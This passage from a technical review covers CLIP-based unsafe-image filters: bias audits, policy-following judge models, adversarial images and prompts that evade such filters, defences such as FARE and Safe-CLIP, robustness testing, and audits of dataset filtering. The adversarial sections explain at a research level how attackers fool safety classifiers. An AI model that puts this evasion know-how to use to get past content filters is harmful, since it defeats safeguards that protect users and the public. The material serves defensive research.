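| Web photographs, ages 30–64 | 3.5% | 4.0% |

On web photographs, LAION's classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. Most of the women it flagged were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. If 1% of the pictures of each sex were unsafe and the classifier caught 90% of them, 58% of the flagged pictures of men would be unsafe, compared with 5% of those of women. The third filter, which doesn't use CLIP, flagged women about six times as often as men, but at much lower rates (1.2% and 0.2%).

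To find out what triggered the errors, Leu and colleagues covered random parts of an image and recorded how the score changed. LAION's classifier responded mostly to faces, especially women's. In one picture it responded most to a woman's face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. The Stable Diffusion checker responded less to faces and more to objects. It flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble something on its hidden list. Neither of the other filters flagged the pictures that showed only food.

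The audit is better evidence about gender than about skin tone, because the photographs showed about eight times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Some of the web photographs may have been suggestive enough for a reasonable person to flag, but most of the pictures were too ordinary for this to explain the whole gap between women and men. Leu and colleagues didn't measure recall, partly for ethical and legal reasons, so the filter with the fewest false alarms may also miss the most unsafe images.

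### Filters that follow a written policy

Newer filters use a multimodal judge, which reads the image together with a written policy. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, introduced models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that return a rating, a category and a reason. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter judge from Google, asks whether the image violates the policy and turns the answer into a score:

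score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL is the log-likelihood that the model assigns to each answer, T is a temperature, and α pulls uncertain scores towards ½. The developer therefore still has to set a threshold and account for how rare unsafe images are.

A written policy can state exceptions, and developers can change it by editing a few sentences instead of collecting new training data. The wording has a large effect on results. On Google's test images, LlavaGuard's F1 for sexual content was 63% with its own policy and 80% with Google's. Two filters can also disagree about an image simply because their developers define "unsafe" differently. When Google's team relabelled part of UnsafeBench under its own policies, so few images still counted as violent or dangerous that the team reported only false positives for those categories.

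Google reports these results for violence on its own test set:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| LlavaGuard, with Google's policy | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 100% | 57% |

The comparison favours ShieldGemma 2, because the test images came from Google's own image pipeline and the team used the best threshold for its model. About a third of the images were violent, so these numbers imply that ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. If 1% of images were unsafe, its precision would be 8%. Everyday images should be easier to classify than those Google generated to probe the policy's limits, but using a judge still requires checking its precision at realistic rates of unsafe images.

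Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of filter on accuracy and speed in *SafeVision*. SafeVision is also the name of their own judge model, and some of them work for Virtue AI, which sells such filters.

| Filter | Kind | Sexual content | Weapons | Violence | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION NSFW detector | CLIP | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0.10 |
| Q16 | CLIP | 7% | 67% | 64% | 0.56 |
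| LlavaGuard, 34B | Judge | 92% | 0% | 21% | 2.18 |
| Llama Guard 3, 11B | Judge | 89% | 26% | 54% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 93% | 83% | 87% | 5.01 |
| SafeVision, 8B, label only | Judge | 97% | 97% | 88% | 0.07 |

The zeros suggest that these test sets contain almost no safe images, since a filter that flags nothing would have classified those correctly. The accuracies therefore measure recall and do not measure false alarms. They show that the LAION detector recognizes only a narrow range of unsafe content, and that a judge can be just as narrow. LlavaGuard flagged none of the weapons. It and Llama Guard 3 also did much worse than general-purpose models on eight further categories, for which every judge received a new written policy and four examples in words. Xu and colleagues attribute this to training on too narrow a set of questions, which teaches a judge its original categories but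 weakens its ability to follow a different policy.

Later tests also found judges unreliable on images. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), one judge scored 0.48 out of 100 on a set of harmful images. On the same set, judges that write out their reasoning before answering scored 71, compared with 66 for faster judges that return only a label, but their lead on text prompts was only about one point. Meta has since replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as accepting text and images together, so the results for the older version may not apply to it.

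### When a CLIP filter is the sensible choice

CLIP filters are still useful where a judge would be too slow, too expensive or too large. LAION's classifier takes up less than 1 gigabyte including its encoder, while an 8-billion-parameter judge needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone at the usual precision. Leu and colleagues ran all three of their filters on one consumer graphics card. A private user or a small company can therefore check images without sending them to anyone.

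Speed is a weaker reason to use CLIP filters than it used to be. In 2024, Qu and colleagues needed about 50 minutes and $20 to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V. SafeVision's label-only mode is faster than the CLIP filters in the table, according to its developers' measurements. But a developer who has already computed CLIP embeddings for another purpose can add a linear classifier with almost no extra computation. The developer can also store the embeddings and recheck them after a policy change without the images.

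CLIP embeddings contain enough information for a good filter if the training data resemble the images it will check. Qu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on them and also fine-tuned LLaVA, using the same labelled images. On new images from UnsafeBench, the linear classifiers had an F1 of 0.859 and LLaVA 0.844. On five other datasets, the linear classifiers averaged 0.752 and LLaVA 0.836. A CLIP filter is therefore reasonable for a generator with a stable style and a narrow definition of unsafe content, but risky where users can ask for anything.

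Researchers often combine filters of different kinds, usually Q16 for general unsafe content and NudeNet for nudity. Together, the two had an F1 of 0.665 on the UnsafeBench categories they cover. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) still used this pair to label its images, then checked its results with LlavaGuard because LlavaGuard works differently from both.

A service can also use a CLIP filter to choose which images to send to a judge. With the threshold from the first row of the earlier table, the filter would send about 2,080 of 10,000 images. At GPT-4o's speed in the SafeVision tests, checking them one after another would take a little over three hours, including the time for the CLIP filter, compared with 14 hours for all 10,000. If the judge had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors were independent of the CLIP filter's, the two together would catch 88% of unsafe images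 with a precision of 47%, compared with 90% and 15% for the judge alone.

The CLIP filter's errors and the judge's errors probably aren't independent, because some judges, including LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder. The judge also isn't given the unsafe images that the filter misses, so people should regularly inspect a random sample of the images that pass.

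## Adversarial inputs to CLIP-based filters, and defences

An adversarial input is one that a person has deliberately chosen or altered to make a model err. A filter's error rate on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how well it handles such inputs. A filter that misses one unsafe image in a thousand does well on ordinary traffic, but someone who can try thousands of images needs only one miss. Researchers have evaded the filters of deployed image generators.

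### Why a search finds errors that ordinary tests miss

CLIP's image encoder responds to changes that people don't notice. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing every value by one or two steps leaves the picture looking the same. Random changes of this size mostly cancel out in their effect on the embedding, but changes chosen to push it in one direction can add up to a large shift. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 13 image datasets. CLIP classified 73.1% of the unaltered images correctly, but almost none after deliberate changes of at most two steps per colour value.

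Anyone can download CLIP's weights and search offline for inputs that a CLIP-based filter misclassifies. The service that runs the filter never receives the failed attempts, so it cannot react to them.

Errors also carry over between systems that share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which generate text with different language models but share a CLIP image encoder. Images altered to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions cut LLaVA's caption score from about 115 to about 25. Using LLaVA to check a CLIP filter's decisions therefore adds less protection than it seems to. The same problem may affect an image generator and its filter. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, and its safety checker uses a CLIP image encoder, so a concept that CLIP represents badly may cause errors in both.

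This matters more when users can upload pictures for editing, because they control every pixel, than when they can only type prompts and so control the image indirectly. For a prompt-only service, the weaknesses of the text encoder are the more pressing concern.

### Single images that match many captions

*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) showed that CLIP can give one image high scores for many unrelated captions. Ten famous paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. An unrecognisable image scored at least 0.54 with all ten titles, and another, which still looked much like an ordinary picture, scored at least 0.45.

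The researchers repeated this with 25 object categories. Their images outscored between 98% and 99.9% of the real photographs of those objects. They also outscored 74% to 89% of the photographs in 975 categories the researchers hadn't targeted, probably because many of the categories are related. BLIP and SigLIP had the same weakness.

Freiberger and colleagues link it to the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Figures from Liang and colleagues' study of the gap show why this is plausible. The average cosine between two captions is 0.51, so a vector pointing at the centre of the captions has an average cosine of √0.51, or about 0.71, with them. Real photographs score far lower, because their embeddings lie in a separate region where even a good match scores about 0.3. An image whose embedding moves out of that region towards the captions can outscore real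 photographs on many captions at once.

The embeddings of the natural-looking altered image and its original had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, which fits this explanation well. Two unrelated photographs average 0.47 in Liang and colleagues' data, so the alteration moved the image a long way in CLIP's embedding space while changing its appearance little.

To test the link, Freiberger and colleagues shifted the image and text embeddings towards each other, which halved the distance between their centres. They chose the size of the shift to keep as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The existing images now outscored only 1% to 3% of real photographs, but new images made for the altered model still outscored 39% to 63%. The new images are the fairer test, since almost any change to a model can spoil inputs made for the old version. The gap seems to explain part of the weakness, and narrowing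 it is a partial defence.

The researchers also trained a separate image classifier to detect the natural-looking adversarial images, with 99.01% accuracy. It would probably be less reliable against images designed to evade it. Its training and test images all came from one method applied to one small CLIP model, and nobody had tried to make them pass the detector. The detector is itself a neural network that responds to small visual traces, so someone with a copy could search for images that mislead both it and CLIP. The detector could still be useful, because such images might be harder to find or look more visibly odd.

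Half of the detector's test images were adversarial, which also makes its alarms look more reliable than they would be if such images were rare. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial and the detector misclassified 1% of adversarial images and 1% of ordinary ones, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### Training the encoder to ignore small changes

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the encoder itself to resist adversarial images. During training, a program searches for the small change to each image that causes the largest error, and the encoder learns to give the right result despite that change. TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, trained the encoder to classify altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This made CLIP more robust on ImageNet but less accurate on other kinds of images.

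Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, needs no labels. For an image x, it minimises

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z within ε of x

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ the one in training and z an altered copy of x. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The loss is small only if every permitted alteration leaves the embedding close to where CLIP originally put it. Fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. The table gives average accuracy on the same 13 collections:

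| Encoder | Ordinary images | Changes of up to 2 steps | Changes of up to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained with a budget of 2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained with a budget of 4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE lowers average accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 12 points, but the loss varies widely by type of image. With the smaller budget, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.1% on pet breeds and from 62.6% to 25.4% on satellite images. A developer should therefore measure the loss on the kind of image the filter will check.

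Because FARE keeps image embeddings close to CLIP's, it can replace CLIP in an existing system without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most twice the relative shift of the image embedding. This bound is less reassuring for a filter than for a classifier. A 1% shift could change a cosine by up to 0.02, twice the adjustment that Stable Diffusion's safety checker makes for its special care concepts, so the filter's thresholds still need checking.

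Newer methods try to lose less. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million web images with their captions and CLIP's own contrastive loss. It also penalises altered images for moving away from their original embeddings, which by itself raised accuracy on ordinary images from 54.3% to 57.5%. They compared several methods on 14 collections, with changes of at most one step:

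| Encoder | Ordinary images | Weaker test | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP resists attacks best but loses more accuracy on ordinary images than FARE does. Its protection is also limited, with accuracy of about 4% in the strongest test when changes of up to four steps were allowed. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, with robustness 16 to 17 points above FARE's but lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) calls the loss from adversarial fine-tuning severe and proposes a defence that works while the model is in use, without retraining it.

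A robust image encoder does not protect against altered prompts. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind FARE to CLIP's text encoder, training it to ignore single-character changes. When they added this text encoder to a model that already had a robust image encoder, accuracy at sorting news articles into topics after the worst one-character change rose from 44.5% to 63.2%. Accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0% on unaltered articles and from 74.7% to 72.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

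The loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs was small only when training excluded changes that produce a different English word. Without the exclusion, accuracy dropped to 65.5%. Changing one letter can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that learns to ignore that change loses the distinction between the two words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test inputs that alter both image and text, though *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) includes such a test for its own fine-tuning method.

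### What a robust encoder does for an unsafe-image filter

Accuracy on pets and satellite images is only indirect evidence about content filters. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests unsafe-image detection directly. It compares LAION's detector, a small classifier on CLIP embeddings, with a simpler filter that finds the most similar image in a labelled collection and copies its label. The attacker could change each colour value by up to eight steps, and knew the encoder but not the rest of the filter.

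| Filter | Safe images wrongly flagged | Unsafe images caught | Unsafe images caught after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 1.8% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Nearest image, plain CLIP | 4.6% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
| Nearest image, FARE encoder | 7.8% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION detector with FARE filter | 10.4% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The combined filter catches far more altered images than LAION's detector alone, but it also wrongly flags almost six times as many safe images. If 1% of a service's images were unsafe, about 36% of the LAION detector's flags would be correct, compared with 9% of the combined filter's.

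The 91% also depends on the searcher's limited knowledge. When Croce and colleagues assumed a searcher with full knowledge of LAION's detector, the detector caught none of the altered unsafe images.

An attacker might also alter harmless pictures, such as a rival's, to make a filter block them. Under this attack, the FARE filter still passed 56.4% of safe images, LAION's detector 13.1%, the two combined 9.3%, and the plain CLIP filter none. Adding the FARE filter to LAION's detector greatly reduces missed unsafe images but makes it slightly easier to get safe ones blocked.

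But robust training can also improve results on ordinary images. Croce and colleagues used a test in which people had judged which of two images was more similar to a reference image. One plain CLIP model matched their choice in 87.2% of cases, and its FARE version in 90.6%. The researchers suggest that robust training suppresses features people can't see and leaves those that relate to the content. Robust encoders could therefore be useful for finding near-copies of known unsafe images, even when nobody is trying to evade the filter.

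### Redirecting unsafe concepts

Safe-CLIP changes what the encoder represents instead of detecting unsafe inputs. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, built 165,000 sets, each with a safe image, its caption and an unsafe version of both. They fine-tuned CLIP so that

T(unsafe caption) ≈ T₀(safe version of the caption)

where T₀ is the original text encoder and T the new one. The image encoder learns the same for images. Two parts of the loss pull unsafe inputs towards their safe counterparts, and another two keep safe inputs where they were. A generator that uses the new text encoder should then draw the harmless part of an unsafe prompt.

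With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of unsafe images fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on Poppi and colleagues' own test prompts, which resemble the training data. On prompts written by real users, it fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. Q16 and NudeNet classified the images, and both make many errors.

Redirecting unsafe concepts seems to reduce Safe-CLIP's accuracy on safe inputs only slightly. Given a safe image, Safe-CLIP ranked the right caption first in 45.3% of cases, compared with 39.8% for plain CLIP. The gain comes from training on similar captions, since a version trained only on the safe data reached 48.1%, about three points above Safe-CLIP.

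Safe-CLIP does much worse on prompts designed to get past filters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four collections of unsafe prompts, some of them adversarial, it removed 34% to 48% of the nudity that Stable Diffusion produced without it. Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker removed 71% to 75%.

Safe-CLIP is also the wrong encoder for a filter. If it works as intended, it gives unsafe pictures nearly the same embeddings as safe ones, so a classifier using those embeddings cannot reliably distinguish them. A service could use Safe-CLIP in its generator, but it should run the filter on another encoder.

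### Comparing a prompt with sets of examples

A prompt filter that compares each prompt with single concepts has a simple weakness: a small change in wording can bring the similarity just below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Disciplined Diffusion, compares the prompt with whole sets of labelled examples. A small network first rearranges CLIP's text embeddings so that harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart. The filter then finds the 11 nearest examples in each set and computes

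s = σ(q(d_harmful, d_harmless))

The two d values summarise how close the prompt is to its neighbours in each set, q is a small trained classifier, and s is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmless. An attacker can no longer evade the filter just by moving the prompt away from one harmful example, because the prompt must also resemble harmless ones.

Because this filter shares the generator's text encoder, it has a chance to detect unsafe prompts even when they are oddly worded. The generator works from the prompt's embedding, so if such a prompt still produces an unsafe picture, the embedding must convey the unsafe content, and the filter receives that same embedding.

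Across all thresholds tested, the filter flagged 91% to 99% of prompts in the four collections. However, 14% to 24% of prompts still produced images that Stable Diffusion's checker classified as harmful, because the later step that blurs unsafe regions sometimes fails. In the main comparison, the full system removed 97% to 99.7% of detected nudity.

These figures are not all consistent. The main comparison gives 99.5% on one collection, while a test of the system's components gives 92.8% on what appears to be the same collection. Blocking flagged prompts outright removed only 74.5% of nudity there, although a filter that flags 99% of the prompts should have removed nearly all of it. The component test suggests that rearranging the embeddings helps, because removal fell from 92.8% to 83.2% without it.

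On ordinary captions, the defence hardly changed image quality (the average CLIP score was 24.45, against 24.56 without it). But an average over 25,000 prompts can hide many images with a small blurred patch, so it doesn't measure the false-positive rate. The adversarial prompts came from earlier studies that targeted other filters. An attacker who knew the example sets could look for wordings that fall between them.

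### Filters on both the prompt and the image

A second filter can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a prompt filter and an image filter each miss 10% of unsafe requests. If their errors are independent, only 1% of unsafe requests get past both. If the image filter misses half of what gets past the prompt filter, 5% get past both. The second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests, independently of the other, together they flag 9.75%. To keep the total near 5%, each filter's false-alarm rate would have to be about 2.5%, and each would then miss more unsafe requests.

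The filters are more likely to fail on different inputs if they use different encoders and training data. A text classifier that doesn't use CLIP could check the prompt, and an image model with its own encoder could check the result. One alteration would then have to mislead two unrelated models. Changing the encoder doesn't by itself make a filter more robust. In Croce and colleagues' tests, a filter built on DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, caught 86.8% of unsafe images, but only 12.7% after the images were altered to fool it.

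Combining other defences has sometimes brought little gain. Poppi and colleagues combined Safe-CLIP with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generator away from unsafe content. On user-written prompts, Safe-CLIP lowered the share of unsafe images from 25.6% to 19.8% with weak steering, but only from 13.5% to 13.0% with strong steering. When Zhang and colleagues added the strongest steering to their method, nudity removal fell from 99.5% to 98.2%, and ordinary images matched their captions less well. Each layer therefore needs testing with the others in place.

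### How to test a claim of robustness

In an adaptive evaluation, someone who knows how the defence works makes inputs against the complete defence. A weaker test can miss errors. In Xing and colleagues' table, TGA-ZSR scored 37.9% in the weaker test, nearly as high as AdvFLYP, but 0.07% in the strongest. Freiberger and colleagues' old images gave a similarly false impression of safety after they narrowed the modality gap.

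Croce and colleagues ran several checks for weak robustness tests. Any defence should fail completely if the attacker can change the input enough, and if one doesn't, the search for adversarial inputs is probably faulty. Running the search for longer shouldn't lower the measured robustness much. A search that uses only the model's outputs shouldn't succeed where one with access to the weights failed.

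The budget should state what the searcher knows and how many attempts are allowed, as well as the size of the change. LAION's detector caught 28.2% of altered unsafe images when the searcher knew only its encoder and 0% when the searcher knew everything, so neither figure means much without saying what the searcher knew. The number of test cases also matters. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence by altering images. None of 150 attempts worked with the more robust FARE encoder, but that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 2%.

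Every robustness figure should be reported with the filter's false-positive rate on unaltered inputs from the service itself, because a filter that blocks everything is perfectly robust. To compare two filters fairly, the developer should set both to the same false-positive rate before altering any images. For example, the developer should test LAION's detector at a stricter threshold, where it also flags 10.4% of safe images, before crediting the whole rise from 28.2% to 91.0% to the robust encoder.

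## Selecting training data by CLIP and aesthetic scores

Image generators learn from pairs of images and captions, which developers usually gather from the web. Many of these captions barely describe the picture because site owners write them as keyword lists for search engines. Dataset builders therefore use scorers to choose which pairs to keep. These choices affect every model trained on the data, and people who use the dataset don't see what the scorers removed.

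### Three filters in a row

LAION-5B is the best-documented example. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find images with alt-text, the description a browser shows if an image fails to load. They discarded pairs with captions under five characters or image files under 5 kilobytes. They then computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each image and its caption, and removed English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, using a multilingual version of CLIP for the latter. The filtering removed about 90% of the original 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions.

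Unrelated images and captions score around 0.15 and good matches rarely exceed 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.28 requires a fairly good match. This removes many useless captions, but it also removes accurate ones that CLIP handles badly, and a picture with its own caption printed on it passes easily. The cut-off applies only to the small CLIP model that LAION used. On another web collection, keeping the highest-scoring 30% of pairs requires a cut-off of 0.281 for that model and 0.243 for a larger one.

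The second filter is for safety. LAION removed images it identified as illegal but only tagged other unsafe ones, so that each user could decide what to exclude. It trained its NSFW detector on 682,000 images, most of which it found by searching for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of keywords. The published test results are for an earlier classifier that didn't use CLIP, which caught 96% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 8% of safe ones. These results are weak evidence of the final detector's accuracy. The final detector flagged 3% of LAION-5B.

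The third filter is the aesthetic predictor, which rates an image from its CLIP embedding alone. Schuhmann lists how many of the 2.37 billion images with English captions reach each score:

| Lowest score allowed | Images kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

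Raising the aesthetic cut-off from 5 to 6 discards 98% of the remaining images. The first Stable Diffusion used the set with scores of 5 or more, about 12 of every 1,000 images that LAION started with. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives an aesthetic cut-off of 4.5 and an unsafe score of 0.1, which it calls conservative.

LAION says images with low aesthetic scores are useful for training CLIP but of limited use for training image generators. A blurred photograph of a kettle can still teach CLIP what a kettle looks like, but a generator trained on it would also learn to reproduce the blur.

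### What filtering gains

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues measured the benefit of filtering in *DataComp* (2023). They built CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, and trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections from it. They kept the training code and the number of examples each model saw the same, so only the data differed. They tested each model on 38 tasks, including classification on ImageNet and retrieval (finding the image for a caption, or the reverse).

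| Selection | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule (English, cosine above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Top 30%, and similar to ImageNet images | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

Models saw each pair about ten times when trained on the smallest of these sets, and about nine times when trained on the last. Random subsets never beat the whole pool, so the gain must come from which pairs the filter keeps. The ImageNet result in the last row overstates the benefit, because the selection favoured images that resemble ImageNet's. The average over all tasks rose by 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 on ImageNet. LAION's rule did best on retrieval, so the best filter depends on the task.

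Filtering also takes little compute compared with training. The small CLIP model processes 1,800 images per second on one GPU, so scoring 50 billion images takes about 7,700 GPU-hours. One of the largest DataComp training runs took about 41,000 GPU-hours.

These results are about CLIP models, and filtering can harm an image generator. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra filter that limited aspect ratio, brightness and a "natural score", and kept 43% of 1.18 billion records. The filter lowered overall image quality and cut a score for rendering written text from 0.52 to 0.12, so the team dropped it. The result shows that a reasonable-looking filter can remove the examples a generator needs for a particular skill, though it wasn't a test of CLIP scores.

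### Who drops out at the similarity cut-off

Gadre and colleagues released the unfiltered pool, so others could check what the CLIP filter removes from it. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the 30% filter to a sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs and compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter keeps. The pairs had no labels for who appears in the images, so the researchers estimated this from words in the captions, from faces, and from the language and website.

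Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 30%. Part of that difference comes from language, since English captions as a whole passed 48% of the time. Some differences followed stereotypes. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also mentioned men, and captions containing "queen" passed more often if they also mentioned women.

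The analysis of faces gave a different result for women. Amazon's face-recognition software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. Faces it labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female, so the excess of male over female images grew from 42% to 64%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that is already smaller loses a larger share of its images. Among the youngest people, female faces passed more often, but above age 20 male faces did.

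The researchers also compared the faces' CLIP embeddings with those of people who had stated their own gender and race. This method also found a gender gap, but a smaller one, with pass rates of 27.6% for men and 24.9% for women. With about 5,500 faces, that 2.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so the true gap could be very small. Race didn't follow the amplification pattern. Images that the method linked to white people made up two thirds of the sample but passed less often than those linked to Latino or Black people. Images linked to Asian people passed least often.

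The effect of language was much larger. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample. If English captions pass 48% of the time and the overall rate is 30%, captions in other languages pass only about 20% of the time, and the English share rises to about 57% after filtering. This gap is expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. Hong and colleagues extend the criticism to LAION-5B's multilingual part, but LAION scored those pairs with a multilingual CLIP, so the effect there may be smaller. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. This difference was smaller among English captions alone, but it sometimes persisted.

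Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next. Their captions have to describe the picture so that customers can find it, and the filter measures how well a caption matches its picture. The filter therefore increases the share of images whose owners sell them under licence. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for lesson materials, also had one of the highest pass rates.

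The audit shows how filtering changes the mix of images, but not why. If one group's pictures appear more often on sites with careful captions, even an unbiased filter would keep more of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that face software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. The changed mix matters to anyone training on the data, whatever the cause.

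### Unsafe material that passed

Before applying the CLIP filter, Gadre and colleagues removed as unsafe about 19% of the pairs they had downloaded, using one classifier for captions and another, built on CLIP embeddings, for images. Hong and colleagues looked for unsafe pairs that these classifiers had missed among 400,000 pairs from websites with a known category. They found 4,104 from sites in an unsafe category, which covers extremism and violence as well as pornography. The CLIP filter, which isn't meant to remove unsafe material, kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, not far below the 30% it keeps overall. It therefore does little to reduce the share of pairs that come from such sites.

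The researchers then read the captions from those sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit, of which 11 had passed the CLIP filter. They estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would pass in the whole pool of 12.8 billion pairs. A count of 11 is too small to support a range that narrow, and a standard calculation gives about 180,000 to 630,000. The researchers didn't look at the images, so these figures don't show how many explicit pictures passed. Explicit sites can host harmless images, and counting captions misses any explicit image whose caption is harmless.

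### What the aesthetic predictor rates highly

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION aesthetic predictor on about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5 and on some 330,000 artworks. They focused on images with scores of 6.5 or more, a set that researchers often use to fine-tune generators. For the web images, they measured which identity words occur unusually often in the captions of that set, using pointwise mutual information:

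PMI = log [ p(word and 6.5+) / ( p(word) × p(6.5+) ) ]

Here p(word) is the share of all captions that contain the word, p(6.5+) is the share of images that score at least 6.5, and the numerator is the share of image-caption pairs for which both are true. If the word is unrelated to the score, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. About one image in 1,900 scores at least 6.5. If one in 950 images with a certain word in their captions did, the fraction would be 2 and the PMI would be positive.

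"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of the words tested. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians appeared more often than words for Jews and Muslims, and words for Asian and African people appeared more often than words for Latino and European people.

PMI is a ratio, so words with the same PMI can have very different counts. "White" and "Latino" both have a PMI of −0.95, which means they appear roughly 40% to 50% as often as expected, depending on the base of the logarithm. But "white" appears in 9,617 captions in the high-scoring set and "Latino" in 26. "Woman" and "women" appear in 15,706, "gay" in 102, "transgender" in 9, "bisexual" in 2 and "non-binary" in none. For words with counts of 2 or 9, a few more images would change their PMI considerably.

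Captions are also a poor guide to race. Taylor and colleagues point out that people rarely mention in a caption that someone is white, so low values for "Caucasian" and "European" don't show that the predictor gives lower scores to pictures of white people. The word "white" doesn't help either, because it mostly described clothes in Hong and colleagues' data.

The 6.5 cut-off is also much stricter than those used in Stable Diffusion's main training. Half of the 1.2 billion images score 5 or more, so no word can be more than twice as common in that half as in the full set. The main training data are therefore probably less skewed than the fine-tuning set. But the audit only covered images that had already scored at least 4.5, so it doesn't show what the predictor removed below that score.

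### Paintings, prints and sculptures

The artworks allow a more direct test because museums record where each piece comes from. Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. These are the results for ten of its 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or more | 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
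| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 4.82 | 2 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

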